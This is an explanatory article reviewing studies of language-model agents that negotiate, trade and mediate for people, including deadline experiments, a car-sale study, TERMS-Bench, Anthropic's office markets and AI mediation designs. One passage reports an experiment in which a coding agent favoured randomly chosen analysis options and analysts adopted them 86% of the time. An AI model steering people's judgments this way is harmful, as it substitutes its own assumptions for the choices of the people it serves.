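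In 60 such games, the proposer offered a plan that benefited everyone only 6 times. When Ali added the number of groups that would gain from each plan, the proposer did so 31 times. Every offer that helped all three groups passed, and the losing party vetoed every other one. The improvement is large, but two of the four plans in each game helped everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one about half the time. A proposer that simply put the requested plan to a vote would have offered one every time.

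Maximising joint value would harm the requesting party, which loses 9 points under the plan with the largest total gain in the table. Whether such a plan passes depends on the voting rule. In 12 earlier games with GPT-4.1, each played twice under each rule, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority voting, and all of them left one group worse off than no deal would have. Only two passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone.

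### Running out of time

Most of these simulations limit the number of turns, which an agent can count, but people more often face a deadline. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model then used in ChatGPT, negotiate a job contract in four, five or six minutes. Each message used up the time it would take to read aloud.

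When the agents were told the time limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations, or 4%. When each message also included the number of seconds left, they reached a deal in 97, or 32%. Their offers were nearly the same in both cases, with an average final joint payoff of about 19,500 points, but they accepted more of them when they could see the time left. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a clock, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, so it was able to negotiate the contract.

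A reminder to act urgently, without numbers, worked even better than the countdown. Telling the agents to track the time themselves raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 2% to 36% but lowered GPT-5-mini from 16% to 14%. Sehgal and colleagues didn't test people under the same conditions, so it isn't clear how many deals a pair of students would have missed by running out of time.

Real-time deadlines also reversed the order of two models from PieArena, where GPT-5 had the highest joint value and GPT-4.1 did worse than the students. Under the deadlines, GPT-4.1 closed 45% of its negotiations and GPT-5 closed 1%. When the remaining time was displayed, those rates were 72% and 3%. GPT-5 reasons at length before it writes, and it got through only about two and a half messages per negotiation. A few more minutes might have restored its lead, so neither result shows which model negotiates better in general.

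Which score a principal should care about depends on its BATNA. A company with three other suppliers loses little if one negotiation fails, so it can use an agent that holds out for a large share. A job candidate with no other offer and only hours to decide needs an agent that can recognise an acceptable contract before the deadline.

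## Whether agents use what they learn about the other side

In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with planning, which suggested that a model can understand its counterpart and still miss the trades. Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce tested this directly in their ten-term car sale by telling some agents the other side's priorities in advance.

### Agents that start with the answer

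The buyer and the seller were both copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. For each negotiation, the researchers randomly set how much each side cared about each issue, so one buyer might care most about the price and the next about getting a blue truck. An informed agent saw a list that sorted the other side's wishes into critical, important and flexible. The researchers also instructed it to exploit the list by always demanding something in return for whatever the other side badly needed.

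Each row below covers 100 negotiations. Utility runs from 0 at the walk-away point to 1 at a party's ideal contract. The first three numeric columns are averages over completed deals, and the last also includes failed negotiations, counted as zero.

| Who had the list | Buyer | Seller | Sum per deal | No deal | Sum per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% | 0.95 |
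| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% | 0.97 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% | 0.99 |

Giving both sides the list raised the sum per deal by less than 5%. When only the seller had it, the buyer gained 0.069 per deal and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss could be chance, but the buyer's gain is too large for that, so the seller's knowledge seems to have helped the buyer instead of the seller. More of these talks also failed. Counting the failures, the buyer's average barely changed (from 0.57 to 0.56), and the seller's fell from 0.39 to 0.31.

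The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another open model. Informing only the seller again helped the buyer (by 0.070) but not the seller. The failure rate stayed at about 10%, however, so the extra failures with Qwen3 may have been due to chance.

### Concessions and what they buy

The informed agents had understood the list. Cosentino and colleagues had a language model read each agent's private reasoning and note what it believed about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and the right direction. Informed buyers' accuracy passed 70% by the middle of the talks. This partly reflects reading comprehension, since their instructions contained the answer, but uninformed agents also did better than chance.

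In one negotiation, an informed buyer noted before either side made an offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service, which were the seller's top three priorities. The buyer then took the first step toward a logroll, adding that the seller cared little about the trade-in allowance or the down payment, "so those are areas I can push on".

To see whether agents followed through, the researchers compared each offer an agent made with its previous one, using two measures:

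concession toward the other side, c = Σ max(0, d_f × Δ_f)

own gain, g = (1/K) × Σ sign(θ_k) × Δ_k

Δ is how far the agent's offer on a term has moved, as a fraction of that term's range. The first sum covers the terms that the agent mentions in its reasoning as mattering to the other side, and d_f is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of term *f* and −1 if less. The second sum covers the agent's own *K* most important terms, and θ_k is its weight on term *k*, which is positive if the agent wants more of the term and negative if it wants less.

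Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a low trade-in allowance, and believes that the buyer wants a lower price and a smaller down payment. It cuts the price from $40,000 to $37,000, a tenth of its permitted range, and the down payment from 30% to 25%, a fifth of the range. The trade-in allowance stays the same. Then

c = 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30

g = (−0.10 + 0) / 2 = −0.05.

The seller has made two concessions to the buyer and moved away from its own goals. It could instead have kept the price, made the same cut in the down payment, and reduced the trade-in allowance from $6,000 to $4,000, also a fifth of the range. This would give c = 0.20 and g = (0 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.10, the pattern of an agent that concedes on one term and gains on another.

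In the experiment, an agent's own gain was usually near zero or negative on turns when it conceded. It was weakest when the agent had the list and its counterpart didn't. Sellers tended to move toward what they thought buyers wanted. Buyers' behaviour depended on the model. DeepSeek buyers also moved toward what they thought the other side wanted, while Qwen3 buyers moved away from it.

But own gain doesn't count what a side receives in the other side's reply. If the seller lowers the down payment and the buyer replies by accepting a smaller trade-in allowance, the seller's turn still scores zero because the buyer compensated the seller in the buyer's own offer. In ordinary haggling, where each side gives up a little in turn, both sides would score below zero even if the exchange was fair.

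The final contracts are therefore better evidence that sellers gave things away. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior didn't get a better price in return. The average price was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer gave way instead. Buyers could have afforded to pay more, because price made up only 17% of their utility and these choices together made up more than half.

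The setting may explain part of this. In a real showroom the customer picks the interior and the dealer rarely minds. A model trained on accounts of many such sales may negotiate the same way, even though the random weights here gave the seller a stake in the choice. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told every agent that making a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was preferable to no deal. Cosentino and colleagues didn't vary the product or these instructions, so neither explanation has been tested.

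### When giving way creates value

An agent that concedes without getting anything in return serves its principal badly, but it can still make the contract more efficient. In the job offer, suppose the two sides have split both issues down the middle, for 50 points each. The candidate's agent learns that the employer cares most about salary and concedes all of it without asking for anything. The candidate drops to 35 points and the employer rises to 85. The total rises from 100 to 120, and the new contract is Pareto-efficient because neither side can now gain without the other losing. It would get a perfect efficiency score even though the candidate lost 15 points.

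Something similar seems to have happened in the car sale. In a second experiment, giving both sides the list cut the average distance to the Pareto frontier from 0.084 to 0.053, a change too large to attribute to chance. With DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 0.109 to 0.074. The agents used what they knew to find less wasteful contracts, but failed to secure the benefit for the side that held the information. That might satisfy a company whose own departments negotiate through agents, but it would not satisfy a car dealer.

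Even with the list, the agents missed some trades, apparently in part because they haggled over price as if it were the only issue. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either side proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. Because utility changes linearly with terms such as price and delivery date, an efficient contract normally sets all but one of these terms at an end of its range, as the logrolled job offer does, and the weights determine which end. The researchers didn't assign opening prices at random, though, so the link between opening and final prices could have another cause.

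### Why one plan failed and another helped

Agents that know what the other side wants may still not ask for anything in return. To make them ask, Cosentino and colleagues had some pairs in the second experiment complete a short plan before every offer. Each agent named a term to concede, a term to demand, and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that".

| | Distance to frontier, without → with plan | No deal, without → with plan |
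|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no list | 0.084 → 0.095 | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen3, both have the list | 0.053 → 0.058 | 13% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no list | 0.109 → 0.120 | 8% → 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, both have the list | 0.074 → 0.066 | 11% → 13% |

Each change in distance is small enough to be due to chance. The rise in failed talks from 13% to 20% isn't convincing either, because Qwen3 pairs with no list and no plan failed 13% of the time in the first experiment and 5% in this one, with the same set-up.

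One pair shows what went wrong. The buyer offered to concede on the down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied that it could include accessories, but needed the allowance back at $5,000. Each package made sense by itself, but both agents were demanding concessions on the same term. They needed to work out which of them valued the allowance more and what the other would accept in exchange for it. The plan didn't require them to do this, and each agent had to write a new plan on the next turn.

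Yet the tracker and planner that Zhu and colleagues added reliably raised joint value for several models. They kept a running record of the other side's limits and best offer, which the one-turn plan did not. This record is the most promising explanation for the different results, because it addresses the problem the buyer and seller had with the trade-in allowance.

Most of the improvement came from models that had negotiated poorly, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 showed no reliable change. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 already reason at length before each offer, so a short form may have added little.

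The job negotiation may also have been easier than the car sale. Its payoffs were fixed, and the two sides shared some wishes, which a tracker can detect quickly. In the car sale, the weights changed every time and talks could run past 30 turns.

The choice of measure probably matters less. Zhu and colleagues reported joint value, which can differ between two Pareto-efficient contracts, so a plan could improve one measure and not the other. But the sum of the two sides' utilities didn't rise in the car sale either. Among informed Qwen3 pairs, it was 1.165 without the plan and 1.159 with it.

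*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that structured protocols led to better outcomes than unstructured chat, but warns that results can depend on the model and the software around it. Running Zhu and colleagues' two steps on the car sale with the same models would show which of these differences matters.

### The right contract, several rounds late

The car sale has no known best strategy to compare the agents with. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses a simpler problem for which economists have worked out what rational bargainers would do. A buyer and a seller agree on an order size and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make, and the buyer can resell it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The gain from trade is largest when the order matches average demand, so a seller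 who wants to propose the best contract has to find out what the buyer knows.

In the theoretical solution, the seller opens with a contract that only a high-demand buyer would accept. If the buyer refuses, the seller learns that demand is low, and the two settle in the second round. Sellers run by language models opened with an offer of 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the high and low demand levels. This is a poor contract for either buyer. If demand varies around its average with a standard deviation of 10 units, as it did here, an order of 60 realises 83% of the possible gain when demand is high and 62% when it is low. The offer is also a poor way to learn about demand, because it isn't designed to draw different answers from the two kinds of buyer.

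The agents then found better terms by trial and error. Across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, they agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. When the researchers penalised delay, the agents realised only 66.2% of the surplus, while ideal bargainers would have realised 96.4%.

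The size of that loss depends on how much value a deal loses each round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a deal in round three is worth 81% of the same deal in round one, and with a factor of 0.4 it is worth 16%. The experiment used several combinations of discount factors, and the total shortfall ranged from 25% to 39%. When two fast programs negotiate, a real principal might lose almost nothing from extra rounds. The discount is more realistic if each round needs a manager's approval. It also removes the advantage of the strongest models. They realised 98.9% of the surplus in 3.25 rounds, compared with 91.0% in 2.75 rounds for the weakest tier, but both tiers end up at about 65% after discounting.

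The agents also knew how costly delay was for the other side, information a hard bargainer would exploit. When delay cost the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer's predicted share of the surplus was about 13%, but buyers actually got 40%. When delay cost the seller much more, buyers got 71%, compared with a predicted share of about 91%. The agents did respond to the difference in delay costs, but the buyer's share changed between the two cases by only about two-fifths as much as theory predicted. The agent whose principal lost less from delay gave away money it could have kept, much as the informed car sellers did.

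### Checking an agent's beliefs against the truth

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of the two negotiators with a program that follows rules the researchers wrote. The program bargains over a single price, and its limit, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are hidden from the agent. A language model puts the program's offers into words but can't change them. Because the researchers know all the probabilities in this Bayesian game, they can calculate what a perfect reasoner would believe after every offer and compare that with the beliefs the agent reports.

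Inferring a seller's limit from its offers is hard even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose a seller asks for $500 and then $470. It could have a limit of $400 and be giving up 30% of the remaining distance to that limit with each offer, or it could have a limit of $350 and be giving up 20%. Its next offer would be $449 in the first case and $446 in the second. Because the program also adds random noise to its prices, a buyer can't easily tell these sellers apart, even though one would accept $50 less than the other.

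Thirteen models each played 1,800 negotiations. Where a deal was possible, all but GPT-4o-mini reached one at least 95% of the time. Those 12 models took between 52% and 69% of the surplus, and Claude Opus 4.6 took the most. A simple rule that moved 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer took 39%, about twice as much as GPT-4o-mini.

Agents with more accurate beliefs about the other side didn't reliably get better deals. Grok 4.20 estimated the program's hidden traits most accurately but ranked ninth in surplus. The leading models' estimates didn't improve over ten rounds, and some got worse.

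Zhang and colleagues also compared versions of the program that followed the same pricing rules but sent different messages. In some versions, the tone hinted at the program's actual stance, and in others it was always neutral. An agent that ignored the tone would have done equally well against both. All 13 models took less surplus when the tone was informative, by up to 6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made them bargain erratically. The loss was smaller when the researchers based prices on real Amazon products, perhaps because a known market price gave the agents a more reliable guide.

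The most direct test of whether agents use information was to give it to them. In one condition, the researchers gave the agent the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the program's hidden traits. In another, they gave it the traits themselves. They then measured how much each step closed the gap between the unaided agent and a calculated reference strategy.

| Agent | Closed by exact probabilities | Closed by then revealing the traits |
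|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% |

Opus 4.7 could exceed 100% because the reference strategy still has to infer the hidden traits from the talks. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse when given the probabilities, and even the true traits closed little of its gap because it could not use the information. The stronger models could mostly use the information when they were given the true traits rather than probabilities. However, Zhang and colleagues mention other tests in which leading models closed only a limited part of the gap even when given the hidden information, so the figures in the table may not hold for every set-up.

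The other side's limit is unusually easy to use, because an agent that knows it also knows almost exactly what price to ask for. By contrast, an agent that knows the other side's priorities in a ten-term sale still has to search thousands of packages for one that gives its principal more and that the other side will sign. Ordinary software does this search well. For example, the trade-off strategy of Faratin, Sierra and Jennings never gives up its principal's points merely because the other side seems friendly. A designer could have the language model estimate from the conversation how much weight the other side puts on each term, and let such a program choose the package. Cosentino and colleagues suggest adding an explicit search over sequences of offers, or training agents on whole negotiations, as Jiang and colleagues did with IterPO.

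Neither remedy would have led the car agents to an option outside the ten terms, because their priorities were random numbers that weren't based on any needs.

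## Trials in which agents represent real people

The principals in the car sale were sets of random numbers, so their agents never had to find out what they wanted. A real person has no payoff table to give an agent. The agent has to learn what the person wants, how badly and why, and a mistake at this stage affects every later offer. Suppose the job candidate's agent swaps the weights for salary and remote work. It wins the full salary demand, gives up all the remote work and scores the contract at 70 points, when it is worth only 30 to the candidate.

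### A market without payoff tables

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a market in December 2025 in which agents bought and sold its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 volunteers from the San Francisco office each received a $100 budget. In interviews of less than ten minutes, Claude asked them what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Their answers became their agents' instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office chat program without consulting the people they represented. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

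Some of the instructions would be hard to express in points. One employee wanted his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy. Another told hers to buy Claude a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had filled in a survey. This design let Anthropic compare how the two models did for the same people with the same belongings.

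| Outcome | With Opus instead of Haiku | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Unlikely |
| Share of listed items sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | Possibly |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Unlikely |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Unlikely |

The average price was $20.05, so a stronger model was worth about an eighth of the price to either side. Anthropic warns that the price effects may be overstated, because the deals weren't assigned at random and Opus agents may also have picked better opportunities.

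These gains mostly shift money between buyer and seller. In one case, the same seller's agent sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when it ran on Opus and for $38 when it ran on Haiku. The $27 the seller lost by having the weaker agent stayed with the buyer. The additional deals could have created new value, but an Opus agent may also have reached a buyer before somebody else's agent did.

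In the all-Opus market, the bike seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled halfway, on $65. The buyer's agent had mentioned that it could add Halloween decorations or paintings to the payment. If the seller had wanted a painting more than the buyer did, both could have gained by trading it for part of the cash price, but neither agent pursued this. The market created joint gains by moving things from people who no longer wanted them to people who did. But most of the negotiations that Anthropic quotes are about price, so the market offers little evidence about trading across issues. Anthropic measured deals, prices and satisfaction, none of which would have recorded an option that nobody had listed.

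### A disadvantage that people did not notice

After the trading ended, Anthropic showed the participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

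The survey is weaker evidence than it seems that people can't tell the difference. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus results to make chance an unlikely explanation, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference. An average of 4 on the fairness scale could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. And because people ranked whole bundles of goods, someone who got the lamp they wanted may not have cared that it cost $2 more.

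The participants could see all four sets of results, but ordinary customers would see only their own. A customer whose agent sold a broken folding bike for $38 would see a reasonable price and never learn that another agent would have got $65. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. The sample was small and self-selected, and the researchers were studying their own company's products on colleagues, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in other markets.

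The gap would matter more if it favored wealthier people. *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article in the Swedish business publication Realtid, cites Michelle Vaccaro, whose prompt-writing competition compared warm and dominant agents. She told the *Financial Times* that agents could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative, but could also widen the difference in bargaining power if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

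### The second snowboard

When the employees met to exchange their goods, one of them collected a snowboard identical to one he already owned. His agent had worked out his tastes very accurately but had missed his existing snowboard, which made the purchase nearly pointless. No list of his likes would have included it. A snowboard's value to someone depends on what they already own, just as early office days are worth 65 points to the candidate only because school ends in the afternoon.

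Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tried to measure how much an agent learns from a short interview. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then went to a trading floor to find them a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's ranking of the same books. The two rankings put 61% of the 45 possible pairs of books in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

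Anthropic calls 61% accuracy surprisingly good for such a short conversation. An agent would get the same score if it knew the right order for 22% of the pairs of books and tossed a coin for the rest, so its guesses are weak grounds for a trade. Suppose two agents swap books because each believes its principal would prefer the other's book, and each belief independently has a 61% chance of being right. Both people would gain in 37% of swaps, one would gain and the other lose in 48%, and both would lose in 15%. Real swaps should go somewhat better, because agents try to get the books they think their principals like most, and it is easier to tell a favourite from a low-ranked book than to order two books in the middle.

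According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they didn't know enough about the participants. Poor trading and missing information both leave a participant with a worse book, but her own ranking of the books makes it possible to separate the two losses. Suppose a participant values books on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best book her agent could have obtained is worth 0.90 to her. The agent misjudges her taste and tries to get a book worth 0.60, but ends up with one worth 0.55. She loses 0.30 to missing information and 0.05 to imperfect trading. An agent that bargained better but misjudged her taste in the same way could recover only the 0.05.

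Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times to compare models and instructions. In these re-runs, the choice of model affected the outcomes of the agents' negotiations more than the instructions did.

### Tough instructions and good ones

In Realtid, half of the agents for the 201 participants were told to be ruthless, and half were told to make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from Haiku to Opus raised scores by about six times as much.

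Project Deal had already produced a similar result. Some employees asked for friendly bargaining because they would face their colleagues afterwards, while others told their agents to open with very low offers. Claude read the interviews and marked which people had asked for aggressive bargaining. Sellers who had asked for it got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference was about $1 and could have been chance. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less.

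Instructions may still matter, because Anthropic tested only one feature of them, the request to be tough. The asking price was also an instruction, and it may have affected the outcome more than the tone did, although people who named high prices may have owned better things. The instructions also came from interviews that asked everyone about the same subjects, which probably made them more alike than if all 69 people had written their own.

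In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), a study from the University of Chicago's business school, people wrote their own instructions for agents that bought or sold on their behalf. The study compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. Outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people, even though the same software did all the talking. The researchers also matched each agent with different counterparts to see which differences depended on who had written the instructions. Who designed the agent mattered as much as the information and code the agents shared, and often more.

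The personality and gender of the people who wrote the agents' instructions helped predict the results, although the agents weren't told either. Sometimes the pattern was the reverse of the one seen when people negotiate with each other, so a good negotiator isn't necessarily good at instructing an agent. *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to get an agent to pursue what one wants "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality.

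The two findings are compatible if what people leave out matters more than how tough they tell the agent to be. Telling an agent to be tough doesn't help if it doesn't know that its principal already owns the snowboard. A good interview could help people who lack machine fluency, because they would only have to answer questions rather than think of everything the agent needs to know. A trial could test this by having some people write their own instructions and interviewing others, then comparing the deals by each person's own ranking.

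### From a paragraph to a payoff table

A program that searches for trades needs numbers, so it can't directly use the sentences from an interview. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) used a language model to convert sentences into numbers. They recruited 781 people on Prolific, a website where people do short tasks for pay, often for researchers. Each person wrote a short description of the tasks they liked and disliked, as advice to a friend who would choose for them. They then ranked 50 tasks that differed in pay, length and kind of work.

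The model read each description and gave every task a utility by reasoning about lotteries. The researchers illustrate this with a person who loves crisp, tart fruit and avoids fruit with pits. The model might give an apple a utility of 1, a banana 0.4 and a cherry 0. The 0.4 means the person would be equally happy with a banana or a lottery that gives a 40% chance of an apple and a 60% chance of a cherry. A ranking would show only that the banana comes second. To trade well, an agent also needs a measure of how strong each preference is, because a person who accepts their second choice instead of their first loses little if it is worth 0.9 and much more if it is worth 0.2.

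Checking the model's numbers was difficult because the people's own rankings were poor. Most people sorted their favourites and left many of the other tasks in the random order in which they first appeared. If a person carefully places the top 10 of 50 tasks and leaves the other 40 at random, even an agent that knows the person's tastes perfectly will match only 68% of the pairs in that ranking. The model's utilities still correlated strongly with the rankings, and they fitted better when people had put more effort into ranking. Even with higher stakes and days to think, MBA students ranking 31 assignments that would determine their course projects also left much of the list unsorted.

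Participants in Project Swap had only ten books to rank, so they probably did better, but the same difficulty applies to the 61% figure. If a participant had cared only about the order of the top three books and ranked the other seven at random, a perfect agent would have matched 77% of the pairs on average.

Rusak and colleagues therefore added a simpler test. Two days later, 704 of the participants returned and picked the task they preferred from up to three. Each task came from a different way of assigning 50 people to 50 tasks:

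- People choose in random order, and each gets the highest remaining task in their own ranking.
- Each person applies for a single task, and chance decides between people who want the same one.
- People spend equal budgets of artificial money on chances of getting each task, guided by the model's utilities.

Participants didn't know which method had produced which task. When few people wanted the same tasks, participants tended to prefer the result of the single application, which often gave them their first choice. When many did, they leaned toward the results of the other two methods.

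So when competition was heavy, a paragraph of advice was enough to find people tasks they preferred to those they got from a single application. The comparison doesn't isolate the model's understanding, however, because the third method differs from the others both in how it assigns tasks and in where it gets the preferences. Running that method once with the model's utilities and once with utilities from the participants would show how much the model gets wrong. The researchers also found large welfare gains in simulations of crowded markets, but they measured those gains with the same model-generated utilities that had guided the assignments, and they acknowledge the concern that this is circular.

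Unlike a ranking, a description lets a model estimate how much a person would value an unlisted option without asking them. When the researchers add a date to the fruit example, the model places it below the cherry, because a date has a pit and isn't tart. Similarly, an agent that knows why the candidate wants to work from home can estimate what early office days are worth to them before anyone has proposed the idea. But the description has to contain the reason. A model given "I like working from home" would probably score early office days low, since they involve going to the office, but it would score them high if given "I have to collect my child from school".

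### What the interviewer should ask

The Prolific participants described which features they liked and disliked, which tells an agent more than a list of demands does. To reach the need behind a feature, an interviewer has to ask another question or two. In the job offer, if the employer's figure and the candidate's salary demand are $20,000 apart, an interview might go like this:

| Question | The candidate's answer | What the agent learns |
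|---|---|---|
| What do you want from this employer? | The higher salary and fully remote work | The positions |
| What would working from home let you do? | Collect my child from school | An interest that other terms might also serve |
| How much salary would you give up for one more remote day a week? | About $9,000 | Weights of roughly 31 for salary and 69 for remote work |
| What will you do if the talks fail? | Stay in my present job | Where to look for the BATNA |
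| What could make a good-looking offer useless to you? | A meeting at four every afternoon | A fact that could spoil the deal |

The third answer gives the weights because five remote days at $9,000 each are worth $45,000, or 2.25 times the salary range. The last question is for cases like the snowboard, whose owner could have answered it in a few seconds.

The evidence for these questions is mostly indirect. Rusak and colleagues gave everyone the same prompt, so their results show that asking for likes and dislikes can work, but not that it works better than asking something else. Support for asking about purposes comes from the gas-station exercise, where considering the seller's interests and purposes helped buyers reach a deal. Those buyers were trying to understand the other side, while a principal talking to its own agent may be more forthcoming, or may never have thought about its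 reasons. The question about useless offers is based on one anecdote. An AI mediator that interviews both sides needs similar answers, but must also decide what to pass on.

How the interviewer phrases a question can also affect the answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical analysis with a coding agent. Where the analysis called for a judgment, the agent favoured a randomly chosen option, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. These were technical choices, and people may hold on to their own wishes more firmly. Still, an interviewer that says "I assume salary matters most to you?" risks recording its own assumption as the candidate's priority. It would be safer to let the candidate answer before offering suggestions.

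An agent can check what it has learned by predicting which of two contracts its principal would choose. It might write down its guess, then ask whether the candidate prefers three remote days at the higher salary or five at the lower one. Ten such pairs take a couple of minutes. An agent that guesses at random gets six or more right 38% of the time, so six right answers are no reason for confidence, but it gets nine or more right only 1% of the time. Realtid reports that the researchers behind the book exchange propose testing whether an agent has understood its client, and some form of certification like the licensing exams human brokers and advisers must pass.

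Principals can also keep the right to final approval, which the employees in the office market did not have. According to the *Financial Times* report that Realtid summarises, Anthropic has considered asking users to sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules, and is weighing how often an agent should check with its principal during the talks. Companies have started with easier cases. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* describes how agents for Microsoft and the bank BNY negotiated the price of US government debt. Microsoft's treasury department had told its agent what deal would be satisfactory. The software let both sides confirm that they understood the terms the same way, and people approved the trade before it went through.

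A treasury department can describe an acceptable bond trade far more completely than most people can describe an acceptable job. Requiring the principal's approval protects both from a bad contract, and it would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. It helps less when the agent has missed a better contract. A candidate who approves the logrolled deal sees fully remote work at a lower salary, and nothing in that contract would prompt a conversation about office days that end early.

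## AI mediators and advisers for human negotiators

The parties are more likely to discuss early office days if somebody, such as a mediator, has heard both sides' reasons. A mediator helps the parties look for an agreement but can't impose one, and it should serve both equally. An adviser serves only one party, as an agent does, but that party speaks for itself. In both cases people still make the decisions, so they can agree to terms that aren't in any payoff table.

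A job candidate can tell an AI adviser everything, but the adviser has to guess what the employer wants. An AI mediator can hear about the candidate's school run and the employer's payroll, but it has to find a deal without telling either side more than the other allows.

### From private interviews to a draft

One way to mediate starts with private interviews and ends with a text that both sides have criticised. In the job offer, it could go like this:

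| Step | What happens | What the other side may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Private interviews | The candidate mentions the school run and says it would otherwise stay in its present job | Nothing yet |
| List of interests | The mediator writes "free when school ends", and the candidate checks it | Only what the candidate clears for release |
| Search | The mediator compares trades and thinks of shorter office days | Nothing, though the mediator may ask the employer general questions |
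| Draft | Office days end early, with the salary 30% of the way toward the candidate's demand | The terms, without the reasons |
| Criticism | The employer says that a client meeting runs until five on Mondays | The objection, in words the employer approves |
| Revision | The meeting moves to the morning, and each side answers yes or no in private | Whether both said yes |

The second step guards against a mediator that attributes interests to people who don't hold them. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh et al., 2025) used a language model to read simulated negotiations and record each party's attitude to each topic. Human annotators rejected 11% of these attitudes, mostly because the model had made them up. If each of ten listed interests has an independent 11% chance of being wrong, 69% of such lists will contain an error. A mediator that wrongly believes the candidate has a long commute may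 propose a travel allowance. The candidate can correct this in a few seconds, but only if they see the list.

A mediator's draft can reveal a secret without stating it. An employer that reads "office days end when the local school closes" can work out the reason, so the mediator needs the candidate's permission before proposing it. The logrolled deal, with fully remote work and the employer's preferred salary, reveals less. If the employer knows only that the mediator looks for efficient trades, it can infer that the candidate puts more than 30 of 100 points on remote work, but not how many more.

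Private answers in the last step protect a party that is willing to accept. If the candidate says yes and the employer says no, the mediator announces only that there is no agreement, so the employer doesn't learn that the candidate would have signed. The mediator also has to be consistent in refusing questions about what a party would accept. If it tells the employer "no" whenever the candidate would reject a lower salary but declines to comment whenever the candidate would accept one, the employer can infer from a refusal that the candidate would accept.

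Software can protect confidential information in a way that a human mediator can't. The model that writes to the employer can receive the draft terms without the candidate's interview, so it can't leak the interview. This doesn't stop a party from lying in its own interview.

Cummins and Jensen (2024), in *Friend or Foe*, tried a shorter version of the procedure. Negotiators who never met entered their preferences into a simulated machine, which proposed the outcome it calculated to be best. The negotiators could accept or amend it. Every pair reached a resolution, the fastest in two minutes.

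### Preparing one party for mediation

Many mediators skip the private interview. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, in which 34% skipped substantive talks with the parties before the first session in civil cases and 61% did so in family cases. Bergen and Kraus built a program to conduct these interviews. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o in four separate roles:

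1. A prediction module reads the party's messages and rates 11 things from 1 to 5, such as how much the party cares about an issue and how frustrated it seems.
2. A dialogue module uses these ratings to write the next message. It works through eight phases, which include preferences, trade-offs and the other side's view, and it may not suggest solutions.
3. A critic module checks each message before the party sees it, and rejects it if, for example, it asks more than one question.
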